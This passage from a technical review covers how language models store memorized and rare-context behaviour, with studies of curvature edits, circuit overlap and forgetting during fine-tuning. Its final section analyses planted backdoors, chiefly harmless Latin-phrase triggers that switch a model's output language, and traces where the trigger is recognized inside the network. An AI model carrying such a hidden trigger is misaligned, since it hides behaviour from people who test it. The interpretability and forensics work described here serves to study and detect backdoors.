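Standard algebra turns A into a set of perpendicular input directions vⱼ. Each has a number μⱼ, the average squared strength of the inputs along it. G gives output directions uᵢ in the same way, and each number λᵢ is the average squared sensitivity of the loss to outputs along uᵢ. In these directions, the weight matrix W is a sum of read-and-write pieces:

Wx = Σ Cᵢⱼ (vⱼ · x) uᵢ

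The estimated curvature of a piece is λᵢμⱼ, which is high when the inputs often contain what the piece reads and the loss often depends on what it writes. The edit ranks pieces by curvature, regardless of the size of each piece's own weight, Cᵢⱼ. It keeps the top pieces until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature and sets the rest to zero. For example, if four pieces had curvatures of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, keeping 60 percent of the total would require the first two.

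The ranking matters for training because λᵢμⱼ is also roughly the average squared gradient for that piece. By the dot-product rule, gradient descent on ordinary text should change the low-ranked pieces little. If a behavior depends mainly on those pieces, its storage is separable even when they use the same neurons as everything else.

In OLMo-2, the directions differed only in degree in how strongly they responded to memorized text. At one late layer, the bottom half of the input directions responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the top tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to other text. In image models that Merullo and colleagues trained, stronger weight decay generally sharpened the separation, so it depends partly on training.

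### Removing the low-curvature directions

In three of the model's 32 layers, Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices, keeping 60 percent of the total curvature. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens from a training document, continued with exactly the next 48. They used one set of such passages to choose the layers and settings and another to test the edit. Exact recall on the test passages fell from 99.9 percent to 3.4 percent.

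The edit also reduced recall of historical quotations, a kind of memorized text that was not used to choose its settings. The model could finish 99.9 percent of the quotations before the edit and 16.1 percent after. BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which individual weights to remove, cut recall of the test passages to 6.0 percent but recall of the quotations only to 60.0 percent. The memorized quotations therefore seem to depend on much the same low-curvature directions as the memorized passages, even though the texts are unrelated.

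The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among at each step, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

The effect on other abilities varied widely. The edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on open-book questions, where the prompt contains the answer. It kept 74 to 86 percent on closed-book questions, which it must answer from memory, and 66 to 74 percent on arithmetic. The table gives some of the individual results.

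| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Finishing historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |

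The two TriviaQA rows cover similar questions, but the model's score fell far less when the prompt contained the answer, so the edit mainly damaged its recall of stored facts and not its ability to understand questions or write answers.

One edit removed most verbatim recall and left reasoning almost intact. This is the strongest evidence of separable storage in models trained in the ordinary way, with no behavior planted for the experiment. The separation is presumably one-way, since reciting a passage still requires the general mechanisms for reading and producing text.

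It is less certain that curvature is what distinguishes the two kinds of storage. The team also tried removing the weakest patterns in certain weight matrices without using curvature data. In OLMo-2 7B this worked about as well, leaving the model with 3.0 percent recall of passages, 17.5 percent recall of quotations and a perplexity of 22.5. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-weight version, where 27.7 percent of the quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6 percent survived the alternative.

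Merullo and colleagues used image recognition to test whether memorization had been hiding a general ability. They gave random labels to 10 percent of the training images, so the model could learn those labels only by memorizing them. After the edit, the model gave the memorized label to 3.5 percent of these images, down from 81.6 percent. It gave the correct label to 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent, although it had never seen their correct labels in training. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. Evidently the model could already recognize objects in the mislabeled images, but the memorized labels had overridden that ability.

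### Why arithmetic suffered

The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, even though arithmetic isn't a rare context in the way a single memorized passage is. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit lowered the model's score on university-level mathematics questions from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26 percent.

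The curvature edit seems to have removed something that arithmetic needs in particular. General damage could also lower arithmetic scores, since a slightly impaired model would probably make mistakes first on tasks that require exact answers. The comparison with BalancedSubnet counts against this explanation, because BalancedSubnet left the model with a slightly higher perplexity, 23.6, but a much better GSM8K score, 61.0 percent compared with 44.7 after the curvature edit.

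Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized many sums as separate items, or it may calculate using precise directions that few other tasks need. In the second case, low curvature would indicate specialized machinery rather than memorization. Either way, a subject can be common even though each piece of machinery it uses is rarely needed. For example, numbers are common in text, but any particular sum appears far less often. To predict whether common-context training will affect a behavior, it is more useful to know how often the model uses that behavior's weights on the data than how often the topic appears.

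### Common and seldom-stated facts

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the edit harmed rarer facts more. They used 26 kinds of factual relation, such as the largest city of a country or the lead singer of a band, roughly ordered by how often the two items in each pair appear together in training text. Accuracy changed by a few points at most on the most common relations but fell much further on the rarest. For naming a company's chief executive, it dropped by 78 percent of its original value.

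This fits the idea that a model stores often-repeated facts in directions that many inputs use, and seldom-stated ones in directions of their own. But the ordering is only approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different text and relies on how readily that model represented each relation linearly, which tends to correlate with frequency. The relations also differ in other ways. For instance, a company's chief executive changes every few years, so the training text will contain conflicting answers, while a country's largest city rarely changes. A stronger test would compare frequent and infrequent facts within one relation.

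Language models can also memorize a passage because it is common. Many of the samples that Merullo and colleagues print are website boilerplate, such as instructions for resetting the zoom. These appear on many pages, but always in nearly the same words, so whatever stores them is of little use for other text. The edit affected a few famous texts unevenly. The edited model could still continue the opening of the US Constitution correctly, but it placed the Dursleys of the Harry Potter books at "Privet Drive, London".

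### Tests in smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment in networks small enough to calculate the curvature of each layer exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which made up 1 percent of the data. When they kept only the 45 highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the classifier was almost as accurate as before on photographs but got less than 30 percent of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so curvature did not separate the two there.

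In another experiment, the team gave 10 percent of the photographs wrong labels. When they measured curvature using only correctly labeled images, the high-curvature directions favored the correct labels. When they included the mislabeled images, the separation weakened in some layers, and it broke down when they edited all the layers together. This is expected from the averaging argument, since the directions that memorized items use no longer look rare when those items make up a tenth of the data. The problem should be less serious in language models, where a single passage is a far smaller part of the training text.

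Bernstein and colleagues also tested how much individual items share directions. They removed the nine directions to which the network's output for one noise image was most sensitive. Removing one image's directions generally did little harm to the network's performance on other images, but accuracy on the noise images as a group fell from 100 to 75.6 percent. The memorized noise images thus shared directions with one another but largely not with ordinary images. When they did the same with a mislabeled photograph, the network's performance on the other mislabeled photographs hardly changed.

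The separation also appeared in small transformers that learned to predict numbers from examples in the prompt. Early in training, these models improved on new tasks, but later they memorized the limited set of training tasks and got worse on new ones. Removing the low-curvature directions from one MLP block restored about half of the lost ability but worsened performance on the memorized tasks. The same edit to an attention layer only worsened performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues' small models also stored their memorized table in the MLP blocks.

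Removing low-curvature directions can also destroy useful features. Bernstein and colleagues worked out when this happens in a simple linear model with d noise features, each with a variance of 1. A useful feature stands out from the noise only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples minus the number of useful features. With d = 100 and m = 400, the threshold is 1.5.

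A feature needed only in rare contexts could easily fall below such a threshold. If its squared strength is 100 when active, but it is active in only 1 percent of inputs, its average squared strength is 1. Curvature measured on common text may therefore fail to distinguish a rare but general skill from a memorized passage, and an edit meant to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text could remove both.

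### Stored items and dispositions

The edit to OLMo-2 did the least damage to procedures that apply to many different inputs, such as following a logical argument or finding an answer in a text. It did the most damage to abilities that depend on particular items or on similarly narrow mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues did not test dispositions such as honesty, so their results do not show which group dispositions belong to.

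A disposition that affects everyday replies should behave more like reasoning, because the model would use its directions consistently on ordinary data. A disposition that matters only when the stakes are high could have low average curvature even if it is a general tendency. A disposition could also be a mixture of the two. After such an edit, the office assistant might lose the ambulance service's telephone number but still write clear instructions, which it does every day.

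## Components shared between tasks, and what fine-tuning one does to another

Researchers have looked for shared components by comparing the circuits of ordinary tasks. In an early comparison, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads.

The prompt in the first task describes Matthew and Robert being at school together and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", which the model should complete with "Matthew". The prompt in the second lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the color of the pencil. The prompts look very different, but both tasks require the model to pick one of several items in the prompt and copy it.

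The researchers traced the circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that copies activity along a chosen route between components. Both circuits start with heads that detect a repeated word, "Robert" in the first task and "pencil" in the second. Both end with mover heads, which attend to a word in the prompt and make it the likely next word. The circuits differ in the middle step, where inhibition heads in the first task steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, which leaves Matthew, while content-gatherer heads in the second steer them toward the color of the object in the question. The first task also uses a negative mover head, which directly lowers the repeated name's score.

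Of the 32 heads that mattered most to either task, 25 mattered to both, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. The other seven were the three inhibition heads, the negative mover and three content gatherers.

### Testing whether the shared heads do the same job

Two tasks can use the same heads for different purposes, so the team tested whether these two tasks share one mechanism. GPT-2 Medium always answered the color question with one of the three listed colors, but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colors. If the mechanism is shared, pointing the inhibition heads at the wrong colors should make the mover heads ignore those colors, just as they ignore Robert.

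The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and the model made no new mistakes. Part of this gain is weak evidence of reuse, because the researchers specified which colors were wrong, and the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1 percent. Changing only the inhibition heads gave stronger evidence, because the mover heads then responded to inhibition as they do in the first task. They paid less attention to the wrong colors and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, and accuracy rose to 81.5 percent.

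Not all tasks share this much. The team also traced circuits for completing a year later than a given one and for naming a country's capital. Only 17 to 25 percent of the components in those circuits also belonged to the circuits for names and colors. The original tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL, although several heads in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads in both tasks. A larger model may have many heads of the same kind and use different ones for each task. If so, it could use the same procedure for two tasks but store it in different weights, and training on one task would affect the other less.

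### Shared components and separate neurons

Li and Subramani studied component and neuron circuits across a wider range of tasks. They tested two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3-4B, on six tasks. Two resemble the earlier pair, with the model completing a sentence with the right name or answering a multiple-choice question about an object's color. The others were addition, Boolean logic and two sets of science questions.

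For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers made a corrupted copy with a different answer. They estimated how much each component or neuron contributed to the difference and kept the top tenth. They defined a task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of its examples.

In the Gemma models, the component circuits for any two tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for naming a person and for Boolean logic were identical. These circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of these, so the overlap shows little more than that every task needs most of them.

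The average neuron overlap across task pairs was at most 0.12 at every circuit size the study tried. At the main setting, individual pairs overlapped by at most 0.19, except for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same collection of exams and overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit had about 850 neurons and shared an average of 25 with another task's circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about nine.

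The tasks were not independent despite this low overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and reduced accuracy on the color and science questions by 55 to 72 percent. Removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26 to 31 percent. Neurons outside a task's circuit may each contribute a little to the task, or the few neurons that two circuits share may matter a lot.

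Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits, but they also showed a problem with averaging over examples. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples of the naming task left accuracy at 100 percent. Removing the most important features for each individual sentence made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features selecting the name vary between sentences. A circuit averaged over many emergencies could likewise include the features for urgent messages in general but miss those that determine how the model responds to a particular one.

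### Reuse or general infrastructure

Li and Subramani argue that a component can appear in two tasks' circuits just because every task needs it. They therefore object to treating shared components as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm, as researchers have often done. Addition and science questions have no obvious procedure in common, but their component circuits overlap heavily.

To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers divided each pair of component circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to each task. Removing the shared part did the most damage to every task except addition. Removing the exclusive parts generally harmed other tasks at least as much as the task they belonged to. But when the researchers removed addition's exclusive parts, addition lost 95 percent of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25 percent.

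In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, a common sign that a head is idle. Another attended to whatever the task was about, such as the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in the naming task.

This objection only partly weakens the case for reuse in GPT-2 Medium. The intervention showed that the shared heads interact in the same way in both tasks, and the low overlap with the year task shows that not every task needs them. But four of the seven main mover heads for the capitals task were also used in the name and color tasks, so mover heads may be general-purpose components for copying.

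An assistant's reply to an emergency may depend more on general components than on an algorithm shared with a routine task. The assistant has to read the message, find the important words and write a reply, whether or not any routine task resembles first aid. Training that changes these general components will also affect the emergency reply, although their use in many tasks protects them from outright damage. More specific neurons have less of this protection. Li and Subramani studied small models and tasks with short answers, and they note that larger models might have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable and specific.

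### The same head in different roles

A shared head may also do different things in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this by changing only the question in the prompt. Each prompt stated whether there was an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. One question asked whether a path led from A through B to C, and the other whether an arrow led directly from A to C.

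The researchers selected three heads at increasing depths, nudged the output of one and measured the response in the deeper ones. In all five models they tested, which had 1.5 to 14 billion weights, the pattern of influence changed with the question. In the smallest model, switching from the path question to the direct one more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 units of response per unit of nudge. Its influence on the second head went from −0.0145 to 0.0010.

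In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers also changed the task without changing the prompt. They calculated the average difference in early activity between prompts asking about the second fact and prompts asking about the first. They added this difference to the model's activity on prompts about the first fact and subtracted it on prompts about the second. Both models then answered the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random changes of the same kind didn't alter any answers.

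Two later heads also became more dependent on the second fact. Its share of their response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen. The weights were the same throughout, so the heads must have responded differently because their input from earlier layers changed. Neither head controlled the outcome alone, since restoring either one to its previous output undid less than 2 percent of the change in the answer.

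So watching a shared head during routine work may not show what it contributes in an emergency. A head that passes along a deadline when the assistant writes letters might pass along the fact that someone isn't breathing. In versions of Gemma and Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned on such questions, the same nudge to one head also produced a squared response in a later head that was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large when the fact could affect the answer as when it couldn't. Predicting how much a weight change will alter each task, and in which direction, therefore requires the gradients in the dot-product rule, not just a list of shared components.

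### Heads found with unnatural inputs

The tasks so far use fairly ordinary text, but Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used inputs that a model would hardly ever receive. Their prompts to Pythia-410M contained 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 copies of A and a cue for an answer. They varied the numbers of Bs and Cs and measured the change in the model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. Depending on the order of the symbols, removing between one and 12 attention heads eliminated 66 to 92 percent of the effect.

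The team then tested whether heads chosen with such prompts also mattered for ordinary language. In the second task, the model read 16 reports about an item, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered whether more reports supported one state than the other. Removing eight heads chosen only on symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for removing random heads from the same layers.

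This experiment comes closest to testing a context that never came up in training, and the model handled it partly with heads it also uses for sentences. However, both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads may belong to the production part of the circuit and have little to do with weighing evidence. Reuse was also unreliable among the symbol prompts. Heads chosen for one ordering of the symbols sometimes reproduced the effect well for another, but sometimes made the match worse than no intervention did.

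### Fine-tuning on one task and testing another

Removing a head is a much cruder change than training it. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* measured how training on one task affects another. The researchers used two datasets for each of three tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models on one dataset at a time, then tested each fine-tuned model on the other datasets. To measure overlap between tasks, they compared the components attached to the 400 most important connections for each task.

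Training on one kind of task nearly always reduced performance on a different kind, but the size of the drop varied enormously. The table gives four of the 96 results for tasks of different kinds.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Overlap (%) | Performance lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Film reviews (SST-2) | Translation (Tatoeba) | 34.3 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Translation (Tatoeba) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 31.5 | 29.5 |
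| Llama-2-7B | Business reviews (Yelp) | Passage questions (SQuAD) | 44.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Passage questions (SQuAD) | Translation (Tatoeba) | 3.5 | 87.8 |

The first two rows show that damage can be much greater in one direction even when the overlap is similar in both. In Llama-3.2-1B, training on reviews reduced translation performance by 83 to 99 percent, while training on translation reduced review performance by 6 to 29 percent. The review task requires only a one-word label, so the model may have learned to stop writing sentences. If so, it could have kept much of its knowledge of French, like the models that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on English.

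The individual results support the researchers' link between overlap and damage in the two smaller models but not the largest. Across the 24 pairs of unlike tasks, the rank correlation between overlap and loss is about 0.6 in Qwen2-0.5B and 0.4 in Llama-3.2-1B, but about −0.2 in Llama-2-7B. The last two rows of the table show Llama-2-7B results that contradict the general pattern.

The size of the internal changes was also a poor guide to harm, because a small change in an important place can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Activity changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, which were often not the layers with the most important components.

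### Freezing the shared components

Tasks that share components may also be alike in other ways, so a correlation between overlap and damage can't show that changes to the shared components cause the damage. To test this, the researchers identified the components that two tasks shared, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the network on the first task. If changes to the shared components cause the damage to the second task, freezing those components should reduce it.

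They tried this in nine combinations of model and task, using Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B. In every case, performance on the second task was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2 to 84 percent. The largest gain was in Qwen's translation after training on questions about passages, and the smallest was in its judgment of reviews after training on translation.

These percentages are relative to the damaged score, so they overstate how much freezing recovers. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning lowers a score from 100 to 20. An 84 percent gain would raise it to about 37, recovering about a fifth of the loss. The rest of the damage must have come through components that remained trainable. Either the method failed to identify them as shared, or they changed the inputs to the frozen ones.

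The experiment also lacks a comparison in which the researchers freeze the same number of randomly chosen components. Freezing any large part of a network limits how much training can change it, which would probably reduce forgetting by itself. The paper doesn't report how well the models learned the first task with the shared components frozen. If they learned it less well, they may have forgotten less because they changed less.

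Even so, this is the most direct evidence that training on one task affects another through components they share. Finding those components required examples of both tasks, as did finding the weights that Yang and colleagues froze.

### How the training method and material affect forgetting

The damage also depends on the training method. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and tested abilities such as common sense and instruction following. The reinforcement-learning model, which had first gone through supervised training, learned the new task more slowly but forgot less. Yet its outputs differed more from the original model's, so similar outputs don't guarantee that old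 abilities are intact.

The researchers also searched each model for the attention heads it used to answer chemistry questions. The supervised model's circuit contained 52 percent of the heads in the original circuit, compared with 68 percent for the reinforcement-learning model. Each circuit included about half of all the heads, so random sets of the same sizes would contain 46 and 51 percent of the original circuit's heads. Supervised training may have reorganized the circuit almost completely, or the search may be too noisy to find the same heads twice. Because the circuits were for chemistry questions, the comparison doesn't show what happened to the heads used for the forgotten abilities.

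When the new material consists of facts, researchers can measure overlap between individual items. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) explains forgetting with a simple model of memory in which the network stores each fact under a key, its internal representation of the fact's subject. In this model, learning a new fact disturbs each old fact in proportion to how much their keys overlap. The researchers compared four kinds of subject for the new facts. With 10,000 new facts, more overlap before training meant more forgetting across all four kinds. When the subjects were random identifier strings, which overlap least with real names, the network lost at most 4 percentage points on old facts even after learning a million new ones. Meaningful subjects caused much more forgetting.

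This kind of overlap is the same in both directions, so if learning about random strings hardly disturbs facts about real people, learning about real people should hardly disturb a fact stored under an unusual key. A rare item could then survive a lot of common-context training if the network represents it distinctly. But the same account predicts more forgetting when the correct answer has only a small lead over the alternatives. A fact that appeared only a few times in training may have a small lead, so even slight interference could erase it.

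### From common tasks to rare contexts

Names, sums, reviews and translations are all common in the text that language models learn from. The fine-tuning experiments still resemble one kind of rarity, because translation never appeared while the model was training on reviews. They show that training on one task can weaken a well-established skill that no longer appears in the training data.

This is less certain for contexts that were already rare when the model first learned them. Behavior in those contexts may depend more on its own directions, as seldom-stated facts seem to in OLMo-2. Training on other material would then change those directions less, and measurements on common tasks would overstate the effect of training on rare-context behavior. Alternatively, the behavior may depend more on general components because the network had too few examples to build specialized ones, in which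 case those measurements would understate the effect. To test this, researchers could repeat the freezing experiment with tasks whose frequency in the original training data is known, and compare freezing the shared components with freezing random ones.

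## Behaviors planted behind a rare trigger

Researchers can create a rare context by training a model to respond in a particular way to a trigger, such as a phrase that nobody would type by chance, and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this a backdoor, because an attacker could use one to hide bad behavior from anyone who tests the model on ordinary prompts.

A backdoor is a cleaner test of how a model stores rare-context behavior than a natural behavior such as giving first-aid advice. Researchers know which training examples planted the backdoor and which prompts contain its trigger, whereas nobody knows which examples taught a model to give first-aid advice or exactly which messages count as emergencies. Researchers can also compare two prompts that are identical except for the trigger, so any difference in the model's internal activity must come from the trigger.

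### A Latin phrase that changes the language

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The team included two harmless triggers in the training text so that others could study them. Each trigger consists of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. The triggers made up less than 0.0001% of the training tokens, and the models saw each example only once.

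The team tested the triggers on 1,000 English documents that were not in the training text. The smallest model switched to French 91.2 percent of the time and to German 89.6 percent, compared with 99.3 and 99.0 percent for the largest model. Godey and colleagues conclude that a trigger can persist through training on trillions of tokens. But the examples were spread throughout the training text, so the models kept training on new ones. The result shows that a model can learn a very rare association, but it is weaker evidence that the association would survive if the examples stopped.

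### Attention heads shared with ordinary French and German

All three models could already write French whenever the trigger appeared in a training batch, so training could have linked the trigger to that ability or created a separate route to French output. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* by looking for the attention heads that carry each trigger's effect and comparing them with the heads that matter for ordinary text in the same language.

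They took 1,000 English passages, cut each one after 20 to 100 words, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. For each real trigger, they wrote ten fake ones from Latin words that split into the same number of tokens, to control for the oddity of finding Latin in an English text.

To find the trigger heads, the researchers ran the model on a passage followed by a fake trigger. They replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, then measured how much this raised the log probability of the first token of the French continuation. To find the heads for ordinary French, they ran the model on an English passage and replaced one head's output with its average output on French passages, with no triggers in either. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects in each case.

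The two sets of ten heads had three to six in common, depending on the model and language, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.18 to 0.43. In the 8-billion-weight model, they shared five heads for French (0.33) and six for German (0.43). Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, and the expected Jaccard overlap for random sets is below 0.01 in all three models. The important heads are mostly in the upper layers, which makes overlap more likely, but two random sets from the top third of the layers would still share only about 0.3 heads on average.

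The shared heads also produced similar outputs in both cases. For each model, the researchers took the head that stood out most in both sets and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output on ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Similarities between French and German outputs were closer to zero. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so trigger training probably didn't create them.

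Ablation gave less consistent results. Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict than removing random heads did, both after the trigger and after German text. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models, which trained on a lot of French, have other ways to produce it that compensate for the missing heads. This explanation is plausible but untested. It would mean that the shared heads can carry the French switch without being necessary for it.

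### Where the model recognizes the trigger

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over existing language circuits rather than form new ones. Their evidence supports this for the part of the circuit that produces the language. Both measurements score a head by its effect on the next French or German word, which favors heads that help with production. But the Latin phrase had no special meaning before training, so some weights must have changed for the model to recognize it as the trigger and not respond the same way to the fake phrases.

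The researchers located this step by copying a whole layer's activity at one trigger token from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one. The model identified the phrase as genuine between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the network, which was within the first four to seven layers in the largest model. Most of the trigger heads are in much later layers, so the model recognizes the phrase long before it starts to select French words.

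Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the steps in between for the French trigger in the 8-billion-weight model. They disrupted the trigger's tokens, restored one part of the network at a time to its normal activity, and calculated how much of the switch came back:

recovery = 100 × (D_restored − D_disrupted) / (D_normal − D_disrupted)

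D is the average score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. D was typically 5.5 with the trigger intact and about −0.9 with it disrupted. A part that raised D to 3.1 would have a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 62 percent.

The model recognizes the trigger in layers 3 to 7 of its 32 layers (numbered from 0). Attention heads in these layers move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last position in the text, where the model predicts the next word. No single head accounted for more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the top ten heads in the layers examined together accounted for 20 to 25 percent. Lasnier and colleagues' ranking of individual heads would therefore miss most of the recognition part.

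When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, none of these heads had a noticeable effect. But when they reordered the words and kept each one intact, the trigger still worked at least 96 percent of the time in four of the five new orders, and 69.8 percent of the time with the words fully reversed. The heads therefore seem to respond to each word separately and add up the results.

### A signal that language probes miss

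In the middle of the network, the trigger signal doesn't look like French. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish French from English at each layer. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. After the trigger, they classified the model's activity as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. Yet the signal must have been present throughout, because disrupting the last position at any layer eliminated the switch to French.

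The last MLP block then turns this signal into higher scores for French words. It accounted for about 62 percent of the effect, almost three times as much as the next largest contributor. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions at right angles to the one that normally distinguishes French from English, and that the final layer treats it much like ordinary French.

The claim that the trigger signal is perpendicular to the direction for ordinary French is the least certain part of this account. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to see, the researchers couldn't find a stable direction for ordinary French either, so there was no definite direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. They acknowledge this and rely mainly on the disruption experiments, which are also limited. The model always predicts the next word from the last position, so anything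 that determines the next word has to pass through that position. Disrupting it sometimes produced nonsense, which suggests that the disruption removed much more than the trigger signal.

Kulumba and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on how they disrupted the trigger. They had replaced its tokens with random noise, which produced garbled text in six of the ten cases they inspected. When they used common English words instead, recovery in the later layers and the last MLP block changed by only about 3 percentage points. But recovery at layer 3 rose from 1 to 47 percent, so the layer where recognition begins depends on the method.

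### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller models to separate the trigger signal from everything else at the same position. They looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary training text or in requests to translate something into French or German. The translation requests rule out features that only respond to a coming change of language. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and never otherwise.

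They then tested whether the best features affected the model's behavior. In one test they switched the features off after a trigger. In the other, known as steering, they added a feature's direction to the model's activity on English prompts with no trigger.

Features that were good detectors often had no control over the language. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers found features with perfect detection scores in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. One attention feature for French had a perfect score, but steering with it produced French only 1 percent of the time, and ablating it didn't reduce the switch to French. Residual-stream features controlled the language much better. In the best run, ablating the selected features reduced the rate of French after the trigger from 82 to 3 percent, and steering with one of them produced French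 on 89 percent of prompts without a trigger.

Some of the ineffective detectors may respond only to the words of the trigger. The comparison texts were translation requests and ordinary samples, so a feature could get a perfect score by responding to unusual Latin, even if nothing later in the network used that feature. Fake triggers like those Lasnier and colleagues used would have identified such features.

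Ablation could reduce the switch to German from 92 percent to zero, but steering with the trigger features almost never produced German. German made up less than 1 percent of the training text, which may be why a single feature wasn't enough to start it. At the last layer, the top-scoring French feature was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but also on many ordinary texts, and it mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features at that layer didn't reduce the switch, apparently because the trigger signal had already turned into ordinary French output.

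The two triggers also shared some components. In the 8-billion-weight model, the same features detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where the researchers could compare them, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37. In the smallest model, the triggers shared no features in any of ten layers. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar trend among attention heads, where the overlap between the French and German triggers rose from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.43 in the largest. Two rare behaviors can thus share components, as the memorized noise images did in Bernstein and colleagues' classifier.

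### Private recognition and shared production

The three studies are consistent with each other if the model recognizes the trigger using mostly separate components and produces the triggered behavior using components it shares with ordinary writing. The table shows how this would work for the French trigger in the 8-billion-weight model.

| Stage | Main location | Shared with ordinary French? |
|---|---|---|
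| Recognizing the phrase | Many heads in layers 3 to 7 | Probably not |
| Carrying the signal | Last position, middle layers | Disputed |
| Writing French | Later attention heads and the last MLP block | Largely yes |

"Private" here describes features and directions, not whole components. The heads in layers 3 to 7 are presumably also used on ordinary text, and none of the studies measured how much removing the trigger's own features would reduce ordinary performance. That measurement would show directly whether the storage is separable.

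The disagreement over the middle stage is partly about timing. Lasnier and colleagues found some of the same attention heads for the French trigger and for ordinary French, and three of these shared heads are in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no part between layers 8 and 30 that consistently added to the signal, although they credited the attention heads in layer 17 with 22 percent of the effect on average, with wide variation between prompts. The measures also differed, since Lasnier and colleagues tracked one French word and Kulumba and colleagues tracked the balance between French and English words in general. A late head that helps select the right French word could have a large effect on the first measure and a small one on the second.

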